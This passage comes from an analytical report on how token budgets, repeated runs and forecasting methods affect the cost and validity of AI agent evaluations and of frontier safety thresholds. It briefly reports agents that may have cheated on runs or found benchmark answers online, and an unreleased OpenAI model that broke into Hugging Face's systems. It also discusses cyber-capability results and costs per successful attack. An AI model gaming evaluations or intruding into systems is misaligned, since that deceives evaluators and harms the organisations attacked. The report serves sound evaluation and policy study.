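| *WebArena-Pro* | 300 tasks, one agent | $166 to about $800 | $0.55 to $2.70 |
| AISI's cyber tasks | one run of up to 50 million tokens | about $10 on average | $10 |

The GAIA bill is an extreme case. Ndzomga found that testing one agent cost a median of $140 on that benchmark and about $800 across all the HAL benchmarks he priced. The agent that ran up the GAIA bill scored only 28.5%, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

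AISI's most expensive cyber run cost less than $60, but AISI points out that the expense comes from running many tasks several times. At $10 a run, testing ten models five times on each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges would cost $35,500.

The other terms in the formula can be very small or very large. Grading cost less than $4 per agent on *WebArena-Pro*. On PaperBench, it cost $1,320 with a small model as the judge. With o1 as the judge, it would have cost about $16,600, twice as much as running the agent. In addition to the $9,700, *Video2World* needed 286 hours on specialised chips to run and score the simulations.

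Staff time may be the tightest limit. METR makes about 1,000 runs for each model, which in theory takes a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Software breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to check runs in which the agent may have cheated.

Published cost figures can leave out a lot. The *WebArena-Pro* figures exclude hosting. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that control robots, warns that a reported budget may cover only the run that produced the result and omit abandoned runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) had to count paid web searches and other lookups when it priced security agents.

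Another team may also have to pay more than the original researchers did. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 through coding subscriptions at about $220 a month each. It estimates that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

A change in the price per token is a poor predictor of the change in testing costs. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's in September 2026, but Artificial Analysis found that at maximum effort Astra cost only about 60% more per task on its main index, because it used fewer tokens. The effort setting made a larger difference, with Astra costing $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum.

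The scaffold can matter even more. On *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software jobs, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another. Across all agents, the median was 7.6 million and the largest run took 877 million, so a few long runs can push the bill far above a budget based on the median. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the most tokens succeeded less often (8.3%) than the fifth that used the fewest (11.3%).

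Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, and that the cost for some models had risen to thousands of dollars. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, which offset the lower prices.

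### More tasks, more repeats or deeper runs

An evaluator with a fixed sum of money can spend it on more tasks, more runs of each task or more tokens per run. Adding tasks or runs reduces random error, while adding tokens reduces the bias that arises because a low token cap understates the score.

If the tasks are a sample of some larger kind of work, the standard error of the average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{r}\right)}$$

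Here $B$ measures how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task, and $W$ measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces both parts of the error, but repeating the same tasks reduces only the part due to $W$. Even after a thousand runs of each of 100 tasks, we can't tell whether those 100 were unusually easy.

Suppose the evaluator of the invented model has $469, tokens cost $1 per million, and half of the variation is between tasks. The money would buy any one of these:

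| Design | Token cap | Standard error | Shortfall from the 10-million score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 10 million | 4.8 points | none |
| 100 tasks, seven runs each | 1 million | 3.8 points | 10 points |
| 700 tasks, one run each | 1 million | 1.9 points | 10 points |

If the evaluator wants to know what the model can do with 10 million tokens, the first design is best despite having the largest random error, because the other two don't measure that. For a team comparing two prompts at 1 million tokens, the third design is best, but few agent benchmarks have 700 tasks, so in practice the team would have to repeat tasks instead.

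AISI made this kind of trade on The Last Ones, its simulated network attack. For three of the older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, which makes the random error about 1.7 times as large. Repeats matter here because success can be rare. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would miss this ability 70% of the time, and five attempts would miss it about 17% of the time.

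Repeating a benchmark multiplies the model cost by the number of runs. Hugging Face calculates that running every test eight times would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench from $9,500 to more than $75,000. However, a single run can make an agent look more reliable than it is. In an example Hugging Face gives, an agent succeeded on 60% of a customer-service benchmark's tasks in one run, but succeeded in all eight runs on only 25% of them.

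Eight runs may still be too few to rank similar models. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran eleven models up to 80 times on sets of mathematics problems and counted the runs needed before the ranking stopped changing. Even with their most stable method, the average was about 27 runs on one contest and 44 on another. This standard is strict, since a single swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change. At 44 runs, PaperBench would cost $418,000 per agent, so nobody is likely to meet the standard on the most expensive benchmarks.

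One recommendation is to calculate an uncertainty interval around each score as results come in, and to add runs only while the intervals are too wide to answer the question. If two models are 20 points apart, a few runs are enough. This saves money on reducing random error but doesn't correct for a compute cap that is too low.

### The cost of each success

AISI suggests using cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed, to help choose a token budget. Like the cost-of-pass described earlier, it divides cost by successes, and the evaluator calculates it at a range of budgets.

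On difficult tasks the curve falls and then rises. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so the few successes are expensive. A larger budget lets more runs finish and brings the average down. Past some point, most of the extra money goes on runs that will never succeed. An invented set of 20 hard tasks, at $1 per million tokens, behaves this way:

| Token cap | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
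|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $40 | $40 | |
| 5 million | 8 | $97 | $12 | $8 |
| 10 million | 11 | $157 | $14 | $20 |
| 50 million | 12 | $517 | $43 | $360 |

AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult challenges. AISI regards the lowest point as a way to measure capability without overspending.

That advice needs some care, because the lowest point in the example is at 5 million tokens, where the model has solved only 8 of the 12 tasks it can solve. A criminal deciding whether an attack is worth the money would care about that point. An evaluator who wants to find the limit of the model's ability should look at the last column and decide how much one more success is worth. A cost of $360 is low if the twelfth task is the only one that would let an attacker take over a network.

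The curve also depends on which tasks it includes. In the 100-task example, the model solves 40 easy tasks almost immediately, so the cost per success rises from the start, first from 25 cents to $1.16 and then to $7.22. An evaluator who used that curve to set the budget would choose the smallest one and learn nothing about the hard tasks.

### Who can pay

Hugging Face estimates that training a leading model costs $50 million to $100 million, so a $40,000 evaluation adds less than 0.1% to the developer's bill. For a university group, it can take up a whole project's budget. One GAIA run can cost more than a doctoral student's annual travel budget, and comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost over $150,000. Hugging Face worries that only developers will be able to produce reliable results on the most expensive benchmarks, and so would be checking their own products.

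Outside evaluators do run large tests, but most depend on grants or donated credits. HAL had foundation grants and free credits from OpenAI, and a grant from METR supported Epoch AI's MirrorCode. The MirrorCode leaderboard requires 90 attempts per model. At $251 each, the cost of Opus 4.7's run rebuilding gotree, those attempts would total about $22,600. At $2,600 each, the cost of a run that took 19 days, they would total $234,000. Epoch AI keeps the leaderboard narrower than the original experiments, with 15 programs instead of 25 and a limit of seven days per attempt.

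Government institutes can more easily afford these tests, and AISI has published some of the largest-budget runs so far. But money doesn't solve the shortage of staff. METR says its limited capacity means it may skip some releases, and in May 2026 its list of time horizons still lacked GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. Private testing firms fill some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues value Artificial Analysis's work but complained in 2025 that such firms kept much of their cost data private. Artificial Analysis now publishes a cost per task.

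### Sharing or shrinking the bill

Developers, academics and auditors often pay for nearly the same runs because each publishes only a final score. Hugging Face wants them to publish full logs in a common format, and argues that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks. HAL has released its logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. Logs can also serve as training data, as when Shi and colleagues trained their early-stopping system on more than 21,000 past runs.

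But old logs can't replace runs of a new model, and a run that stopped at 1 million tokens can't show what would have happened at 10 million. Public logs can also leak answers. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which agents on one benchmark had found the answers online. METR protects its private tasks by using only providers that agree not to retain the data.

**Free model access.** A developer can give outside testers free credits for less than the retail price, since it pays only for the computing. These credits could cover the largest item in most testing bills. But the company being tested would then decide who can afford to test it, and testers who need credits for its next model would have a reason to go easy on the current one. A public fund that bought the tokens would avoid this conflict of interest, at the expense of taxpayers or donors. Under either arrangement, testers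 would still need to find people to check the runs.

Early stopping can cut the cost of failed runs. In the 100-task example, these runs use 350 million of the 469 million tokens, and a rule that stopped each of them halfway would save $175. Some failing runs are easy to detect. One agent on *SWE-Marathon* made the same tool call 877 times in a row. McFadyen and colleagues used a guard against repeated answers, which would catch similar loops of submissions.

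It is hard to tell the 35 runs that will never succeed from the 10 that will succeed late, as some of AISI's cyber runs did. A stopping rule that ends those 10 early loses the successes that the evaluator raised the budget to find.

In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), running only a fifth of the tasks cut the cost of one SWE-bench Verified evaluation from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 points. But a subset chosen at a low compute budget may omit the tasks that need a high one.

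## Whether short runs can predict long ones

Evaluators who can't afford long runs could test models at smaller compute budgets and extrapolate the capability curve to larger ones. If the forecasts were accurate, evaluators would no longer have to choose between realism and low cost.

Brown wants benchmarks and developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. His example is a state actor that spends more than $10 million on one task. Few evaluators could pay for a benchmark at that rate, so he suggests measuring performance at affordable budgets and extrapolating to larger ones.

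The projection would have to extend far beyond the token budgets tested. At $1 per million tokens, $10 million buys 10 trillion tokens, which is 100,000 times the 100 million that AISI allowed on its simulated network attack, The Last Ones.

### Two models with the same early scores

The simplest method is to extend the straight line that many capability curves follow on a logarithmic axis, adding the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. Because a score can't rise past 100%, some researchers instead fit an S-curve that levels off:

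$$S(x) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (x_{\text{mid}}/x)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model reaches half of it, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose two models both score 30% with 0.1 million tokens and 40% with 1 million. A straight line predicts 60% for each at 100 million. S-curves with different ceilings pass through the same two points and give different forecasts:

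| Curve through both points | At 10 million | At 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50% | 60% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 51% | 62% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 60% | 48% | 53% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 45% | 44% | 45% |

Model A's score stays on the straight line, while model B's follows the last row and stops at 45%. The two early scores don't distinguish the models. Even for A, the forecast is rough, because it equals the first score plus three times the gain between the two budgets, which triples any error in that gain. With one run on each of 100 tasks sampled from a broader kind of work, the forecast's standard error is about 9 points.

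McFadyen and colleagues check for a plateau by measuring the gain over the last doubling of the budget, but this would not help much at 1 million tokens. Model A gained 3.0 points over that doubling and model B gained 2.2, a difference of less than one task in 100. At 10 million tokens, the gains over the last doubling would be 3.0 and 0.7. Continuing all 60 failed runs to that budget would cost at most $600 per model at $1 per million tokens. A would solve about ten more tasks and B about four, a difference that is suggestive but could still be luck.

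The money may be better spent continuing a random 20 of each model's 60 failed runs to 100 million tokens. About 7 of A's and 2 of B's would succeed. This would cost up to $2,000 per model, instead of $6,000 for all 60.

The logs of the failed runs are also evidence, since they show how many runs reached the cap and how many stopped on their own. *BAGEN* (2026) asks the agent either to estimate the lowest and highest budget it will need or to declare the task impossible. The benchmark counts false aborts, since the agent may wrongly declare a task impossible.

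### Treating cut-off runs as censored

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored observations, offers a way to combine the 20 long runs with the 40 that stopped at 1 million tokens. A standard estimate of the share of tasks still unsolved at a given budget is

$$\prod_j \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of unsolved runs that the evaluator is still observing at stage $j$, and $d_j$ is the number of those that then succeed. For model B, 60% of the tasks are unsolved at 1 million tokens, and 2 of the 20 continued runs succeed later. The estimate is $0.6 \times (1 - 2/20) = 54\%$ unsolved, or a score of 46%. For model A, with 7 successes, it is a score of 61%. The 40 shorter runs drop out of the second stage and don't count as failures there.

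This works only if the decision to stop a run carries no extra information about how the run would have ended. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a step limit that the evaluator fixes in advance plausibly meets this condition. The paper excludes runs that ended because the software could not read the model's output. By the same reasoning, evaluators shouldn't treat a run as censored if they stopped it because the model kept repeating itself.

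*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* meets the condition by design. After a user's ordinary run, its method continues the run to a stopping point drawn from a known distribution. The method limits the average extra resources used per task and uses the results to bound when later runs will succeed.

Survival methods reduce the compute needed to gather evidence about long runs, but they can't estimate anything beyond the longest run without an assumption about the shape of the curve. An evaluator can therefore learn very little about runs of 10 trillion tokens from twenty runs of up to 100 million.

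### From a few attempts to thousands

A well-funded user can also spend compute on many separate attempts. Evaluators measure the result with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model makes $N$ attempts at each of $M$ tasks and gets $C_i$ of them right on task $i$, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

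The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $N$ are all failures. If 2 of 10 attempts at a task succeed, 56 of the 120 ways to draw three attempts contain no success, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%. The formula works only when $k$ is no larger than $N$, so estimating pass@1,000 from 10 attempts requires an assumption about how the success rate grows with more attempts.

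Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, proposed one (the first author is Bradley Brown, not Noam Brown). They made up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks, and found that coverage, their name for the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, often followed

$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b})$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, both negative when coverage rises towards 100%. If coverage is 20% with one attempt and 40% with ten, this law gives 59% with 100 and 74% with 1,000.

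The law can't describe a model whose share of solved problems levels off below 100%. Yet the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts. The law also fitted poorly for one Llama model on a set of formal proofs. And because Brown and colleagues fitted the law to results they already had, a close fit doesn't show that it can predict new ones.

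A forecast of coverage is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. With one Llama model on mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Methods that had to choose one answer, by voting or with a scoring model, improved at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. These methods stop improving at several hundred attempts according to the paper's abstract, but at about 100 according to its detailed results.

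An unreliable checker doesn't solve the problem. Hariri and colleagues warn that it can let through wrong answers as the number of candidates grows. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

### How accurate the forecasts from few attempts are

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested such forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem. The problems came from programming contests, mathematics and attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. In the main comparison, each forecasting method used 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 per problem for a set of 128.

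A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts predicted poorly, often giving success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues' own method was the most accurate. It estimates how the success rate per attempt, $p$, varies across problems by fitting a beta distribution, a curve that can take many shapes. It then averages $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts, over that distribution. An older method also fitted beta distributions but first sorted the observed success rates into bins, and its forecasts for many attempts were consistently too low.

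In a simulation with only 256 attempts across 64 problems, the new method's forecast of pass@1,000 was typically off by about 0.4 points, compared with 17 for the older method. But the simulation favored the new method, whose main assumption is that success rates follow a beta distribution. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the assumption was exactly right.

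Real benchmarks may contain problems that the model can never solve. In another simulation, half the problems had a 30% success rate and the rest were impossible, so the true score with many attempts was 50%. When every problem got the same number of attempts, the forecast was too high. A run of failures doesn't show that a problem is impossible. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem will fail all of 78 attempts about 46% of the time, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues therefore recommend using more of the attempts on the hardest problems, which matter most for the forecast. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already traced the growth of pass@k at large $k$ to the problems with success rates close to zero.

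These forecasts assume independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, so they don't apply to an agent that learns from its mistakes during a long run.

### Forecasts checked against longer runs

In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company ByteDance tested directly whether the early part of a long agent run predicts the rest. They gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. They fitted the S-curve above to each model's average score over the first 6.5 hours, with time in place of tokens, and used it to predict its scores for the remaining 5.5 hours. The typical error was below 1 point for all five models.

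This is the best evidence that short runs can predict long ones, but the forecast covered less than a doubling of run time. Scores rose only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hour 6 and hour 12, so even a forecast of no change would have been off by less than 5 points.

The paper's table of scores allows a harder test. Here is what a straight line through the scores at 2 and 4 hours predicts for 12 hours:

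| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | Forecast for 12 hours | Actual score at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 56.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 33.1 | 31.0 |

The forecast is almost exact for GLM-5.1 but too high for the other four models, with the largest error, about 5 points, for the strongest model. An evaluator might accept errors of this size over a threefold increase, but the same curvature would make a straight-line forecast useless over a 100,000-fold increase.

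A straight-line forecast would also have been wrong in *When Agents Slow Down*, where the agents' gains shrank. The study compares pairs of solutions to the same task and rates them in Elo points, as chess players are rated. If an agent made independent attempts and kept the best, the best of $n$ would beat the best of $m$ with probability $n/(n+m)$. That is a lead of $400\log_{10}(n/m)$ points, so ten times as many attempts would always add 400. Several agents gained faster than this at first, so a line fitted to their early gains would have overestimated their later ones.

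Several short runs aren't a reliable substitute for one long run either. On 17 *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in a continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six two-hour runs averaged 36.1. But on a shape-packing puzzle in *When Agents Slow Down*, splitting 100 million tokens among three runs beat a single long run by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons.

Individual tasks are much harder to forecast than averages. One *EdgeBench* agent spent 12 hours reconstructing the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal, and only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. Between the fourth and fifth hours it found the main problem, and its score on one component, worth 30% of the total, jumped from 64 to 89. A smooth curve through the first four hours would not have predicted the jump. In *When Agents Slow Down*, one agent's gains on the packing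 puzzle fell below those of independent attempts at 38 million tokens, a point that the curve for the wider benchmark did not predict. This is a serious problem for Brown's example, because a state that spends $10 million on one task cares about that task, not an average.

Predicting a result within the benchmark's usual budget is easier than predicting one beyond it. Shi and colleagues' early-stopping system reproduced the full-run ranking of 16 agents almost exactly (rank correlation 0.991), but this doesn't show that anyone can predict how the agents would perform with more compute.

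### What short runs can miss

Some tasks can't be completed with fewer than a certain number of tokens. On The Last Ones, a curve based on completed attacks would be zero up to 30 million tokens. Counting completed steps instead gives the evaluator data to fit a curve to at smaller budgets, but the last steps may be harder than the early ones.

Models also solve few hard tasks in short runs, so forecasts based on those runs depend heavily on luck. If a model solves 1 task in 100 with 0.1 million tokens and 3 with 1 million, extending a straight line on a log scale of tokens gives a forecast of 7 at 100 million. If the model had solved 4 tasks with 1 million tokens instead of 3, the forecast would be 10.

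A model that is told its budget may also use a different strategy in a short run than in a long one. Telling the model it has 100 million tokens and stopping it at 1 million doesn't fix this, because the evaluator might see only preparation, such as building tools.

Other behaviour appears only in long runs. Research cited in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that accumulated context can make agents perform worse or stop too early. A run that never fills the context window can't show how an agent performs after its history has been summarised several times. *When Agents Slow Down* found that agents lost their advantage over independent attempts at that stage. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, conclude that only a month-long run can show for certain what a model will do after a month.

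### Minimum informative budgets

In its July 2026 summary, AISI calls it an open question whether runs with less compute can predict performance at high compute budgets, and says it is developing methods for making such predictions. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the share of tasks a model can solve repeatedly has stopped rising with more compute. As of early December 2026, AISI does not seem to have published results from either project.

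Evaluators could use a minimum informative budget to decide when they can stop adding compute, which is a more modest goal than forecasting a score at 10 trillion tokens. In the two-model example, this budget might be somewhat above 10 million tokens for B, while A would still be improving at 100 million. Evaluators would need to check each new model separately, since newer models tend to keep improving at larger budgets.

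The check can also give a false answer when tasks require a minimum number of tokens. On The Last Ones, an evaluator who saw no completed attacks at either 5 million or 10 million tokens could conclude that reach had levelled off at zero. AISI's finding that token needs grow with human working time reduces this risk somewhat, because it suggests that 10 million tokens are too few for a 20-hour attack.

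## Which budget should decide whether a model is safe to release

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can measure, or reliably forecast, what it would do with the largest budgets. Many base the decision on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

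OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each kind of risk. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches the High level, and also during development if it reaches the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

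The token budget can determine whether a model appears to pass such a threshold. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview took over the network in The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had capped attempts at 10 million tokens, it would have concluded that the model could not do this.

### What is possible and what is cheap

A safety decision has to cover both what a well-funded attacker could achieve with the model and what will become cheap enough for many people to do. The first depends on the high end of the capability curve and the second on the low end. Some thresholds hint at which end matters, including those in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The last column of this table is an inference from the companies' wording:

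| Threshold | What the model must do | Budget that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, biological and similar weapons | Help "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Small to medium |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | Small, since many attacks must be affordable |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Large |
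| Google DeepMind, automated AI research | Replace any of Google's AI research teams at roughly the same total cost | The cost of the human team |

Evaluators have to specify both the attacker's budget and the attacker's skill, because neither can be reliably inferred from the other. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, concerns "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and some novices may be rich.

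If a model can carry out an attack on a small budget, an attacker with more money can do at least as much with it. But a failed attempt on that budget shows only that the attack isn't cheap yet, and a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

Long runs can be inexpensive at current prices. According to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*, Carbon costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens during an introductory period. With the mix of stored, new and output tokens assumed earlier for long runs, 100 million tokens would cost about $28. If a model at that price matched Mythos Preview's 30% success rate, an attacker would pay about $92 on average for each network taken over.

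Attacking a real company would probably cost more than attacking the simulated one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. These conditions make the test easier than a real attack, but a token cap makes it harder, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

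The high end is much harder to test, because the $10 million that Brown imagines a state spending on one task is far beyond any evaluator's budget.

Even a well-funded attacker may be detected, because a company that runs the model on its own servers may notice a customer who spends millions on hacking. The company can't monitor someone who has downloaded or stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a thief still has to pay for inference, so stolen weights are worth less if the model needs a lot of it.

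### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google reviewed the risks of earlier versions. Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* in August 2025, and The Decoder reported that the company had done a full review under its safety framework because of the model's "exceptional differences" from earlier ones. Google released the first Gemini 3 version in December after a period of safety testing, according to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra Users*.

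In February 2026, Google released a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google reported in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that the new version scored 84.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Doshi (2025) had reported 45.1% for the December version in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. Google explained its benchmark methods in *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* but did not publish a risk evaluation with the upgrade.

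The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, wrote that skipping the risk report after such a jump in ability "seems nuts". He added that it creates a bad incentive if companies that disclose nothing escape the scrutiny that more open companies get. Google corrected its first statement, then said that its framework did not require a new evaluation, but that it had done extra safety testing and would share the results soon.

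Noam Brown replied that the critics had missed the real problem, which was that models were being measured without accounting for inference compute. He argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for more inference could already go far beyond what Deep Think can do. If developers routinely tested what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold, he argued, releasing Deep Think would probably not change the risk much, because it would mainly give users an easier way to do what the tests had already covered.

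Brown assumed that the new Deep Think was an existing model with more compute. But Deep Think turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet released, so outsiders could not have reproduced it by building a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro. This makes the case a poor example of his point, though the point may be right. thezvi adds that even when the underlying model is old, working out how to use a lot of compute well takes effort. A company that sells a ready-made scaffold saves attackers that effort too.

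Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published soon afterwards, reports that Deep Think did "considerably worse" than the ordinary mode on cyber tests after accounting for inference costs. Setting cost aside, Google still found no sign that Deep Think was more capable, even at high levels of inference.

On this evidence, the upgrade added little cyber risk beyond that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the card gives no token counts or scores for the cyber tests, so readers can't tell what "high" meant. Deep Think is also only one way to use extra compute, and the large cyber gains AISI measured came from long agent runs instead.

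### What the companies' documents require

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to addressing the compute budget directly. When testing for dangerous capabilities, the company seeks to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. It does not specify how much inference compute is appropriate, but it accepts that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, and that tests therefore need to be conservative.

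Google's rules for retesting focus on changes to the model. The company tests a new model before its first outside release, then considers another full assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It checks for such changes after further training. It isn't clear that these rules would lead to a new test if a user gives an unchanged model a hundred times as many tokens.

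OpenAI aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, reports that the company treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. It plans to combine cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with rarer and more rigorous "Deep Dives". One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm could not already be caused with existing tools at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or "for that cost". Under that criterion, a model could create a new risk just by making an old kind of attack cheaper.

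*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to a critical threshold and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the old text dated from 2023, before reasoning models. Brown had made the same complaint about safety frameworks in general.

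Recent findings also show risk at both ends of the curve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and biology, including Luna, the cheapest. A safeguard that covered only the expensive flagship would have missed Luna. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies Astra as Critical in cybersecurity based on what it can do "with the right tools and access". Google's risk report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, states that the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching several thresholds.

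Outside reviewers rate Anthropic relatively well. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, credits the company with "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and of scheming. The institute also found that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

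Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 ICML poster, proposes adding annexes with specific rules on compute to the EU's code of practice, which already requires external validity. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget users can set per call and test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget available in deployment.

The proposal would make tests easier to compare with real use, but a limit per call doesn't limit the total compute an attacker can use. Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task, and an attacker can also start the task again. The proposal would need a budget for the whole task, which a developer can't simply look up in its own settings.

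### Training thresholds and cheaper inference

Laws often use training compute to decide which models need close attention. The EU's AI Act applies its rules on systemic risk to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). Ord argues that inference scaling threatens this approach, because a developer could train a model below the line and then raise its performance with inference. His rule of thumb is

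$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = P + 0.7 \times I$$

where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, $P$ is the number of orders of magnitude in training compute and $I$ is the number added at inference. If a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP gets 10,000 times as much inference as usual, the formula gives $24 + 0.7 \times 4 = 26.8$. It would then perform roughly like a model trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP.

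Caparelli Piochi calls this "threshold decoupling" and gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example. R1 took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, well below the EU's threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. A strong model can therefore fall below the threshold, but the example doesn't show that inference alone made R1 strong, since DeepSeek had also trained it to reason.

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, tested Ord's concern in August 2026. (MIRI's governance team proposes an international ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, though the analysis doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view.) He found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. He estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute would take a 25-fold increase in inference compute, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

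This is almost exactly Ord's exchange rate, since $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$. The two sources differ on how far a developer can keep substituting inference compute for training compute before reaching a plateau. If a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP stops improving after a tenfold increase in inference, Ord's formula gives it an effective training compute of $10^{24.7}$ FLOP, still below the EU's threshold. Ord accepts that many methods reach plateaus, and that a model like GPT-4 might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he thinks developers are quickly finding ways to push the plateaus further out.

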